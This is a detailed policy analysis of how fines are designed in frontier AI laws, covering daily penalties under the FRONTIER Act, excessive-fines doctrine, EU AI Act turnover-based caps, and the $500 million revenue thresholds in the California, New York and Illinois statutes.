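This is right in one situation. If a false statement stays on a developer's website for 30 days and 50,000 people read it, a court that followed *Johnson & Johnson* might consider counting readers, or at least each place where the statement appeared. With a clause that counts a continuing violation by the day, the developer has a good argument that the total is only $30 million. Likewise, the state could no longer multiply the missing framework violation by three models.

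The argument does not extend to separate violations. A developer that has no framework and has also failed to report an incident breaks two duties, and each violation continues. The sentence in the federal bill multiplies the fine for a violation by the number of days it lasts, and does not merge different violations into one. The sponsors read it this way too, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the fine in the FRONTIER Act as up to $1 million "per violation per day". This developer would therefore face up to $2 million a day.

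The cap would also rarely matter. On the most natural reading of the state laws, the penalty for a missing framework is at most $1 million in each state, however long it is missing. The federal maximum exceeds that on the second day. Over 30 days, California's law would be harsher only if a court found more than 30 violations in the same conduct.

### Omissions that continue and acts that end

A daily fine works best when a company can end the violation at any time and gains a little from each day it doesn't. Suppose keeping its framework secret is worth $100,000 a day to a developer, and the state is sure to notice and collect the maximum fine. Under a flat maximum of $1 million, the developer would lose money by withholding the document for nine days and make money by withholding it for eleven. Once it had broken the law, the flat fine would give it no reason to stop. With a fine of $1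 million a day, each further day would cost it ten times what it gained.

With a daily fine, the legislature also doesn't have to guess how long violations will last. A flat fine large enough to deter a year's delay in this example would have to exceed $36.5 million, which is excessive for a document that is one day late.

Charging by the day suits one-off acts poorly because the maximum fine depends on how long a violation lasts. For a one-off act, that length has little to do with how serious the violation is, and the developer can't change it by acting carefully afterwards. If a developer knowingly makes a false statement in a transparency report, the violation probably lasts only for the day of publication and carries a maximum fine of $1 million under the FRONTIER Act's general clause. A developer that forgets to publish its framework for a month could owe $30 million, even though the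 false statement may have done far more damage.

Many violations are somewhere in between. Suppose a developer releases a model without a test that its framework requires. The violation could end on the day of release, or it could continue for as long as customers use the untested model. On the second reading, the maximum fine for a model on sale for 200 days would be $200 million. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975), after a company had acquired other bakeries in breach of a Federal Trade Commission order. The Court held that the violation continued while the company kept the bakeries, so daily penalties applied. It reasoned that Congress had added daily penalties so that companies wouldn't accept a single fine as the price of ignoring an order.

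By the same logic, a court could treat the untested model as a continuing violation until the developer tests or withdraws it. Unlike a flat fine, that reading would give a developer that missed the test a reason to run it late. It would be hard to justify for the false statement in the transparency report, because the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to "make" an inaccurate statement, and a developer makes it on the day of publication, however long the report stays online.

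Daily fines also grow large when nobody notices the violation, and a flat fine is clearly better in such cases. A company violates the Act if its framework lacks a required topic, and reasonable people can disagree about whether two vague paragraphs cover it. If the Justice Department decides after two years that they don't, the maximum fine is $730 million, even if the company believed all along that it was complying. The general five-year limit on federal penalty suits would still allow fines for about 1,800 days.

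The fine would keep growing while a company disputed such a charge. After 18 months in court, the company could owe about another $550 million. Most companies would rewrite the two paragraphs immediately, which may be what the state wants, so judges would seldom get to decide what the required topic involves.

A legislature could avoid most of this by starting the daily charge when the state notifies the developer. The developer would pay a flat fine for the period before the notice and a daily fine if it then failed to act. The emergency orders are close to this design, because an order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, and it must include a timeline for compliance. Alternatively, the legislature could limit the total, as SB 1047 did when it capped a cloud company's fines for related violations at $10 million. The FRONTIER Act's general clauses have neither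 a notice requirement nor a total cap.

### The constitutional limit on large totals

A statute may allow a very large total, but the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". The Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this limit binds the states as well as the federal government.

The leading case involved a failure to report. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash. Taking the money was legal, but he had not declared it, as the law required for any amount above $10,000. The government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this would be unconstitutional because a fine must not be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. The money came from a lawful source and was going to repay a lawful debt, the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000,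 and the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving.

A developer fined for a missing document could cite *Bajakajian* to argue that the state lost only some information, and that a maximum of $1 million per violation shows how seriously the legislature took the offense. The state has a decent answer. The information in *Bajakajian* was of little use to anyone, whereas failing to report a theft of model weights could keep other people from protecting themselves. That answer is much stronger for a missing incident report than for a framework published a month late. The Court also said that judges should defer to legislatures on the proper punishment, so a bill that expressly charges $1 million a day would get more deference than a prosecutor's creative way of counting violations under a law that doesn't mention days.

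California's Supreme Court turned the test into four factors in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). The tobacco company had given away free cigarettes at public events, and the law made each gift to a member of the public a separate violation. A trial court imposed a fine of $14.8 million. The Supreme Court agreed that the company had broken the law but sent the case back for a closer look at whether the fine was excessive. A clear unit of violation therefore doesn't protect a fine from challenge. The factors are:

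- the defendant's culpability
- the relationship between the harm and the penalty
- the penalties in similar statutes
- the defendant's ability to pay

For a $30 million fine over the framework that was missing for 30 days, the first factor depends on whether the developer forgot or refused. On the second, the state would have to explain how the public was harmed that month, which would be hard if the framework turned out to be sound. The third factor favors the developer, since state law would probably set a maximum of $1 million for the same failure. The fourth factor varies most between companies. The fine is 0.15% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 5% for one with $600 million, and the smaller company may be losing money.

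Johnson & Johnson also argued that its fine was excessive, but ability to pay did not help its case. The Court of Appeal upheld the $302 million penalty, which was well under 1% of the company's net worth. Legislatures set flat fines without regard to wealth, but under this test a California court can uphold a larger total against a richer company. Courts outside California are less certain to consider ability to pay. The US Supreme Court did not consider wealth in *Bajakajian* because the defendant had not raised it, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it matters.

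The factor would matter most for small developers under the FRONTIER Act, which requires any company that has trained a frontier model to publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. A developer with $10 million in annual revenue that published a report 30 days late could be fined up to three times its annual revenue. A judge could choose a much smaller fine, since the Act sets only a maximum. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day, so a judge who thought the fine absurdly high for a small company could reduce it only by finding it unconstitutional.

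## Fines set as a share of worldwide revenue

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore takes the company's size into account, whereas in California, judges consider what a company can afford when they decide whether a fine is excessive.

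### How the percentage and the fixed sum fit together

The percentage takes over from the fixed sum at €500 million of turnover.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €15 million | No turnover |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
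| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

For small companies, the fine therefore works like a flat one, and it takes up a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. A developer with turnover of €50 million could lose almost a third of a year's sales. In New York, a developer of that size would face no fine for the same kind of failure.

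The Commission considers duration when setting a fine, so a framework that is missing for a year should draw a larger fine than one that is missing for a week, but the maximum does not increase with the length of the delay. It is less clear whether two unrelated breaches would share one maximum or each have their own.

### How the Commission reaches a fine

The European Commission has to prove intent or negligence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's file.

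The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it was continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. Investigative steps, such as a request for documents, restart the five years, up to a total of ten. Time the provider spends challenging a decision at the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count.

A fine may therefore come long after the violation, but the Commission can act sooner against a dangerous model. Before it opens proceedings, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

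The regulation has no formula for the amount of a fine. A provider with turnover of €20 billion can be fined at most €600 million, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the fine for a late document should be €100,000 or €100 million.

### Article 99 and the rule for small companies

Article 99 sets the fines for most other breaches of the Act, such as those by companies that sell AI hiring tools. Prohibited practices, which include social scoring, carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Most other breaches carry up to €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. For large companies, the maximum is whichever figure is higher.

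For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 sets the maximum fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A start-up with turnover of €10 million that engaged in a prohibited practice could owe at most €700,000 (7% of turnover), instead of €35 million. Read literally, the rule sets the maximum at zero for a start-up with no turnover.

A 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, the next size class up, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million could owe up to €3 million for an ordinary breach and up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

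The rule covers only the fines "referred to in this Article", so it does not help a small company that provides a general-purpose model. Suppose two start-ups each have turnover of €10 million. One sells a hiring tool that breaks the Act's requirements, and its maximum fine is €300,000. The other releases a general-purpose model without the required documentation, and its maximum is €15 million, fifty times as much. There is a case for a higher maximum for general-purpose models, because other companies build products on them and a fault can spread, but a difference this large is hard to explain.

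### Whose turnover counts

Many laboratories belong to larger groups, and whether Article 101 applies to the laboratory's turnover or the group's affects the size of the fine more than any other question about the article. For a laboratory with turnover of €1 billion in a group with €300 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million based on the laboratory's turnover and €9 billion based on the group's.

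*EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the 3% as a share of "worldwide group turnover". This is consistent with how EU law handles fines elsewhere. In competition law, an "undertaking" is an economic unit, which can consist of several legal entities. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2009) that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to control its conduct, so the two normally count as one undertaking. In *ILVA* (2025), it applied the same concept to data protection and held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

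A subsidiary could argue that only its own turnover counts under Article 101, not the whole group's. Article 99 uses the word "undertaking", while Article 101 gives the Commission power to fine "providers", which might mean only the legal entity that develops the model. The implementing regulation doesn't settle whose turnover counts. But this reading would let a group shrink its maximum fine from €9 billion to €15 million by putting its model into a subsidiary with no sales, so a court would probably be reluctant to adopt it.

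It is harder to determine whether a minority investor's turnover counts. Suppose a technology company owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies its computing. Under the competition rules, the company's turnover would count only if the company had decisive influence over the laboratory, which depends on voting rights, board seats and how the two behave in practice. A large supplier can have a lot of leverage over a laboratory without having decisive influence.

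Under the American state laws, by contrast, a richer parent changes nothing once a developer is over $500 million.

### Why the fine keeps its weight

Fines set as a percentage of revenue have the clearest advantage when larger companies gain more from a violation. In the earlier example, where each day of testing cost 10% of a day's revenue, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed made a developer with $500 million in annual revenue wait about a week, but one with $20 billion wait only four hours.

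A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. That is enough to make a company wait about 110 days for testing if detection is certain, and about 22 days if the chance of paying is 20%. These figures are the same whether annual turnover is €500 million or €20 billion, so they hold as a company grows, without any amendment to the law.

The percentage limit keeps pace with inflation because turnover rises with prices. The €15 million limit loses real value, but this mainly affects companies whose turnover stays below €500 million.

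A percentage of turnover is also fairly easy to calculate, because companies of this size usually have audited accounts. Disputes can arise over exchange rates or which subsidiaries to count, but they are minor compared with those that SB 1047's compute formula would have caused.

The maximum fine can depend heavily on which year's turnover is used, though. Freshfields gives the base as turnover in the "preceding financial year", and under the similar wording in EU competition law this normally means the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. Suppose a developer breaks the Act in 2027, and its turnover is €4 billion that year and €12 billion in 2029. On that reading, the maximum fine for the violation would be €120 million if the decision came in 2028 and €360 million if it came in 2030.

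### The same violation at a laboratory and at a conglomerate

A company's turnover does not measure how much it gained from a violation or how much harm the violation did. Suppose a specialist laboratory with turnover of €1 billion and a phone manufacturer with turnover of €300 billion each train a similar model and each save €10 million by skipping the same test. If the chance of having to pay a fine is 20%, the fine must exceed €50 million to deter either company. A maximum of 3% of turnover limits the laboratory's fine to €30 million, which is too low, but allows a fine of €9 billion for the manufacturer, 180 times the amount needed.

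The comparison slightly understates the case for a percentage. If the manufacturer builds the model into phones that a billion people use, a fault could do far more harm than the same fault in the laboratory's product, and a delay would cost the manufacturer more. Some of its turnover is then a reasonable proxy for the stakes. But if half of its turnover comes from washing machines, that half adds €4.5 billion to the maximum fine despite having nothing to do with the model.

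Economists have made this complaint about EU competition law for years. In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) examine fines on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. They point out that a cap based on total turnover favours specialists. Under the Commission's 2006 guidelines, the fine starts as a percentage, up to 30%, of the company's sales in the market where it broke the law. The Commission adjusts that amount for the length of the infringement and adds 15% to 25% of a year's sales in that market for deterrence. The result can't exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

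If two companies each sold €1 billion a year in a cartelised market for five years, and the Commission used the highest percentages, each fine would be €1.75 billion before the cap. A company that sold nothing else would pay only €100 million, because its cap is 10% of €1 billion. A conglomerate with total turnover of €300 billion would pay the full €1.75 billion, because its cap is €30 billion.

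In a summary of their article, Bageri and colleagues say that firms at risk of fines might avoid new markets or split up their business to reduce their liability. In AI, this would mean a group selling its laboratory to lower its maximum fine from €9 billion to €30 million. The economists doubt that this is common in competition law, where they hope companies choose their markets for better reasons. It seems even less likely in AI, since a group would give up a valuable business to avoid a fine it may never receive.

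In the cartel example, the cap affects only the specialist, and the conglomerate's fine still starts from its sales in the relevant market. Article 101 sets no such starting point. The Commission could largely solve the conglomerate problem by publishing guidelines that start from what the provider earns from the model and treat the 3% only as a cap. For models given away or used mainly inside other products, it would need another starting point, such as the cost of the model or the number of users.

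### How fines on revenue affect prices and profits

Bageri and colleagues also found problems with fines based on sales in the affected market. Suppose a cartel sells Q units, earns revenue R(Q) and has a cost of c for each unit. An authority catches it with probability β and takes a fraction φ of its revenue. If the cartel has run its full course by then, its expected profit is

(1 − βφ)R(Q) − cQ

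The cartel maximizes its profit by selling until one more unit would bring in c/(1 − βφ), whereas without a fine it would sell until one more unit brought in only c. The fine on revenue therefore acts like a rise in costs, and the cartel sells less and charges more than an ordinary monopolist would. A fine on profit would not change the price, because it reduces revenue and costs by the same proportion.

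In one of their simulations, each unit costs 30, the chance of a fine is 40% and the fine is 30% of revenue. With the demand they assume, the cartel's price rises from 65 to about 67. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 11.35%. If the authority stops the cartel 70% of the way through its life, it falls by 7.78% instead. The effect disappears if the fine is large enough to deter the cartel, so the damage is greatest at intermediate levels of enforcement.

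Bageri and colleagues argue that managers are more likely to adjust their prices with a possible fine in mind as fines and detection increase. They are replying to the objection that few managers would do so.

The effect is probably negligible under Article 101. Even if the Commission always imposed the full 3% and had a 20% chance of catching the violation, βφ would be 0.006, compared with 0.12 in the simulation. With the same costs and demand, the price would rise by about 0.14%. A developer that wanted to reduce its expected fine would also have much better options than raising prices, such as publishing the missing document.

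Differences in profit margins matter more for AI. Bageri and colleagues found that, among companies the Commission had caught in cartels, revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 times at Exxon Mobil and 117.4 times at Panasonic. A fine set at the same percentage of revenue would therefore take about 20 times as large a share of profit at Panasonic as at Nippon Electric Glass. Suppose two AI developers each have turnover of €10 billion, but one makes a profit of €4 billion while the other spends nearly all of it on computing and makes €100 million. The maximum fine for each is €300 million, which is less than a month's profit for the first and three years' profit for the second.

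The economists would base fines on illegal profit or on the harm to customers. They prefer the American cap for cartels, which is $100 million, twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greatest. This is good advice for cartels, because experts regularly estimate how much a cartel raised prices when they assess its victims' claims for damages. It is much harder to follow when a developer hides a bad test result. Nobody outside the company knows what an honest report would have cost it, and the harm may be a small increase in the chance of a disaster that never happens. Turnover is a crude substitute for the gain and the harm, but the Commission can look it up.

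### Young laboratories with little revenue

Laboratories can spend billions before they sell much, so a fine based on turnover is weakest in the years when they are growing fastest. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, gives the example of SSI, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever after he left OpenAI, which it describes as worth $32 billion. For a laboratory of that value with no turnover, the maximum fine under Article 101 would be €15 million, roughly 0.05% of its value.

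The fixed sum keeps the maximum from falling to zero, but it is small compared with what the laboratory has at stake. If the chance of paying the fine is 20%, it deters only violations worth less than €3 million to the laboratory. SB 1047's formula would have worked better here because it did not depend on the developer having customers.

In the EU, the gap affects only providers that have placed a model on the EU market, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply before then. It remains for a well-funded company that gives its model away or has only just begun to charge for it, since a percentage of its turnover may be small. A legislature could address this by raising the fixed sum, or by using the higher of a percentage of turnover and a percentage of spending on AI.

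### How far EU fines fall below their caps

The EU has used percentage caps for longer in data protection and competition law, and even the largest fines there have usually been well under the limit.

| Fine | Cap | Amount | Approximate share of annual revenue | Approximate share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data protection, 2023 | 4% | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
| Google, Android, 2018 | 10% | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | 44% |
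| Apple, music streaming, 2024 | 10% | €1.8 billion | 0.5% | 5% |

Ireland's data protection regulator imposed the fine on Meta, and the Commission imposed the other two. The General Court later cut Google's fine to about €4.1 billion. Each share is based on the parent company's revenue in the year before the decision.

If fines under Article 101 fell in the same range, a provider with turnover of €20 billion and a maximum fine of €600 million would pay between about €30 million and €265 million. That is probably too high for an ordinary case, because the range comes from some of the largest fines European regulators have ever imposed, over conduct that lasted for years and affected millions of people. A provider that files its documentation late is likely to pay far less.

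The gap weakens the complaint about conglomerates, since a €9 billion maximum matters little if nobody expects a fine near it. It also weakens the argument that the fine remains significant as companies grow, because the maximum rises automatically with turnover but the actual fine rises only if the Commission chooses to take size into account. The Commission did so with Apple. Nearly all of the €1.8 billion fine was a lump sum, added because the usual calculation would have produced a fine too small to deter a company of Apple's size.

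### American proposals to use a percentage

No US frontier AI bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to set its fines as a percentage of revenue. Even the bills that impose daily fines base them on fixed amounts.

The closest proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic, which in June 2026 published a policy framework under which governments could block dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework primarily for the US federal government. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework's civil penalties would be "tied to global annual revenue" and would increase with repeated violations, as does Quartz (2026). Neither news report gives a percentage, and the size of the fines would depend heavily on it. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 0.005% is $1 million, the same as California's maximum, and 3% is $600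 million.

By October, Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and was showing it to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The article describes the bill's outside evaluators and the power to have a court suspend a model, but not its fines, so it is unclear whether the bill still ties fines to revenue.

If Congress adopted a percentage, the Eighth Amendment could limit its use for minor violations. At 3%, a developer with $60 billion in revenue could face a $1.8 billion fine for a missing document. Under *Bajakajian*, courts compare the fine with the gravity of the offense. The developer's revenue has no bearing on how serious the missing document is, even though the developer could easily afford the fine.

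<!-- Editor's note, not for print: page S1 (text of Article 101) was not used. The researcher's tool barred that article and said not to look for it elsewhere, and taking it from the Commission's site appears to fall under that bar. The full list of conduct that triggers an Article 101 fine, the complete list of factors and the detail of court review are therefore missing and need a permitted source. No replies to Bageri and colleagues were among the pages. The Akzo Nobel and ILVA rulings, and the Meta, Google and Apple fines with their revenue shares, come from general knowledge and need checking. -->

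## Revenue thresholds and the developers they leave out

A fine based on revenue is weak against a developer that sells very little. Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, such a developer may face no fine at all, because the attorney general can seek one only if revenue is above a threshold.

### What counts towards $500 million

All three states use the same test, which counts the gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost word for word.

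Gross revenue is what a company takes in from sales before subtracting costs, so a developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still count as large. The definition isn't limited to AI or to sales in the state, so sales of any product count, apparently anywhere in the world. Money from investors doesn't count.

None of the acts defines gross revenue further, which could matter for developers near the threshold. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps 20%. Depending on the contract, the developer may record the full $600 million as revenue or only the $480 million it receives.

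A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and the companies that share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $20 million in sales therefore counts as large if its parent sells $300 billion worth of phones. A laboratory with $300 million in sales also counts as large if its owner controls another business with $250 million in sales.

Because revenue is counted by calendar year, a company whose financial year ends in June has to combine parts of two years' accounts. A developer's status can also change every January, in either direction.

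### Duties without fines

Under the laws in New York, California and Illinois, a developer with $400 million in revenue has some duties but faces no fine for breaking them. California's penalty clause begins "A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit", and the clauses in New York and Illinois are also limited to large frontier developers.

| Duty in all three states | Who has the duty | Whom the attorney general can fine under the act |
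|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Any frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents | Any frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Any frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
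| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large developers | Large developers |

The daily charge in New York and Illinois for a missing disclosure statement covers "any person", but only large developers have to file one.

If a developer below the revenue threshold hides an incident, the state might use California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, but the developer could argue that the legislature deliberately spared smaller companies. Even if the state won that argument, a $2,500 fine for one unreported incident would do little to deter developers.

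SB 53's whistleblower rules work better against small developers than its fines do. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees.

California's legislature seems to have left small developers out of the fines on purpose. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

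A duty without a fine can still be useful. Most companies try to obey the law, and one that already publishes transparency reports will find it easier to meet the fuller requirements when its revenue passes $500 million. Relying on companies to comply without a fine works for routine disclosures, but is much less reassuring for incident reports, because the company that most needs to file one also has the strongest reason not to.

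### Why New York dropped its compute test

The RAISE Act as first passed covered developers based on their total compute spending, not their revenue. It also set a cost threshold for each model. According to A&O Shearman, a frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute, or be distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation rule would have narrowed the gap that SB 1047 left for distilled models.

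In December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the full text of the act with a version that included SB 53's revenue threshold. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had reviewed the document, reports that the new text was nearly identical to SB 53.

Hochul's stated aim was to match California and set "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in Mondaq. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

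There was also political pressure. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes vehement opposition from AI companies and their representatives. Transformer had earlier reported that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. President Trump was also promising an executive order against state AI laws, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. Copying SB 53 may have looked safer, though it is hard to know how much each pressure mattered.

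The $500 million figure came from negotiations in California. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53, on top of the compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee lists the increase among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then adopted the same figure.

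New York's switch from a compute-spending test to a revenue test removed some developers and added others. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on compute and had no sales could have faced a fine under the original act, but can't under the amended one. The amended act does cover a company with $600 million in revenue that trained its only frontier model for $70 million, which the original would have left out. A developer also stayed above the original threshold once its total spending passed $100 million, whereas a company can fall back below the revenue threshold if its sales drop.

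### The case for a revenue line

A revenue threshold avoids the disputes over training runs and chip prices that come with a compute test, because companies already calculate their revenue.

Each year, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for judging a threshold. A revenue threshold is simple and gives fairly good advance notice, because a company knows on 1 January roughly what it earned the year before. But if a training run lasts past New Year, the developer may start the run below the threshold and finish it above.

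Outsiders can't easily verify a private company's revenue. New York's disclosure statement must list a developer's owners, offices and contacts, but the act doesn't specifically require it to include revenue. This hardly matters for the best-known companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which New York already expects to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. It could matter for a private laboratory whose revenue might be $450 million or $550 million.

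The revenue threshold spares only the few startups that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size costs about $139 million on the earlier assumptions, so the compute threshold already excludes almost every startup.

Revenue thresholds do little to exempt academics either. Stanford University takes in several billion dollars a year, so it would be well over the $500 million threshold if it trained a frontier model. In practice, universities fall outside these laws because they can't afford the computing power to train one. Morrison Foerster notes that New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, while California has no such exemption.

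The best argument for the revenue threshold is that larger companies can more easily afford to comply. If the framework, the regular summaries and the necessary staff cost $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 15% for one with $20 million. But the second developer has also spent at least $139 million on a training run, and $3 million is about 2% of that. A company's AI spending is often a better guide than its revenue to whether it can afford a safety team, at least while its funding lasts.

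### Regulating companies or models

A threshold can target dangerous models or powerful companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for targeting companies. They think training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, partly because developers can also improve a model by letting it use more compute when it answers. They also point out that many serious risks depend on a company's conduct, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Such conduct affects everything the company builds, so rules triggered by individual models are poorly suited to regulating it.

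This argument supports a threshold based on the company, but not necessarily on its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to use annual spending on AI research and development, and give $1 billion as an illustration. Their test would include a well-funded lab with nothing to sell and leave out a retailer with large sales and a small AI team.

In July 2025, Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a proposal for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. To spare smaller companies, it suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. Anthropic gave these figures as examples and invited startups to comment. A law that applied to developers meeting either threshold would cover a laboratory that had no sales but spent $1 billion a year, while a law with only the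 revenue threshold would not.

Under the state laws, a developer can be fined only if it has both a large model and large revenue. Revenue matters only after the developer crosses 10^26 operations, so the argument over compute thresholds also affects who can be fined. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training and it roughly tracks capability. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

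Hooker's objection matters most for fines when companies catch up with older models using less computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After two years, a company could match an older model trained with 10^26 operations using only 2.5 × 10^25. If it had never trained anything larger, it wouldn't be a frontier developer, and no state could fine it under these acts even if it had $60 billion in revenue. The leading developers would stay covered because they keep training larger models.

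### A laboratory with billions of dollars and no sales

Critics of revenue thresholds often cite Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's lab, which is valued at $32 billion. SSI said at its founding that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing until it had built one.

SSI had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, enough to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It isn't publicly known whether it has done so. If it has, it is a frontier developer in all three states, but none of them can fine it for breaking the duties in these acts if neither it nor any affiliate has significant revenue.

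The harm from leaving out developers with little revenue depends on the danger in question. A model that nobody outside the company can use won't help an outsider build a weapon, and a developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a model. For these purposes, the law can reasonably exempt a company until it has customers.

A model can be stolen or escape its developer's control even if it has no customers. The safety framework is supposed to address both risks, and its ten compulsory topics include how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself needs those two parts most, but it doesn't have to write a framework if it has no revenue.

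A defender of the revenue threshold could reply that very few companies are in this position, and that investors will eventually want them to sell something. The fine itself would make little difference to such a company, since $1 million is about 0.003% of $32 billion. The missing duty to write a framework is a greater loss, because a company that would ignore a $1 million fine might still obey a clear legal requirement.

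### Adding a spending test

Congress's drafts changed on this point within two months. Under the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum observed, a company needed revenue above $50 million to count as even an ordinary frontier developer. A laboratory with no sales would have had no duties under the draft's frontier rules, a larger gap than the one in the state laws.

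The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has no revenue requirement in its lowest tier, so its reporting duties and daily fines would apply to such a laboratory once it trained a frontier model. It would also have to report more than the state laws require. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

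The two higher tiers have thresholds for both three-year revenue and three-year spending on AI. For a large developer, these are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and for a very large one, $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. It would have to file incident reports, but would not need a framework, an annual audit or registration.

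The bill's sponsors emphasize spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, similarly says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and not on startups. Spending will usually determine whether the higher tiers apply to a company with customers, because the revenue requirement of $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year. Even that small requirement could determine whether they apply to SSI.

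New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would close the gap more completely by covering developers that spend more than $1 billion on models over three years, regardless of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

The table shows how the tests would treat four hypothetical developers, each of which has trained a frontier model at a compute cost above $100 million. The last column assumes that RAISE Act 2.0 would keep the $500 million threshold as an alternative to the spending test.

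| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | State laws' $500 million line | RAISE Act as first passed | FRONTIER Act's higher tiers | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales | None | None | $2 billion | Below | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Growing laboratory | $300 million | $450 million | $3 billion | Below | Covered | Covered | Covered |
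| Phone manufacturer | $300 billion | $900 billion | $800 million | Above | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Leading laboratory | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | Above | Covered | Covered | Covered |

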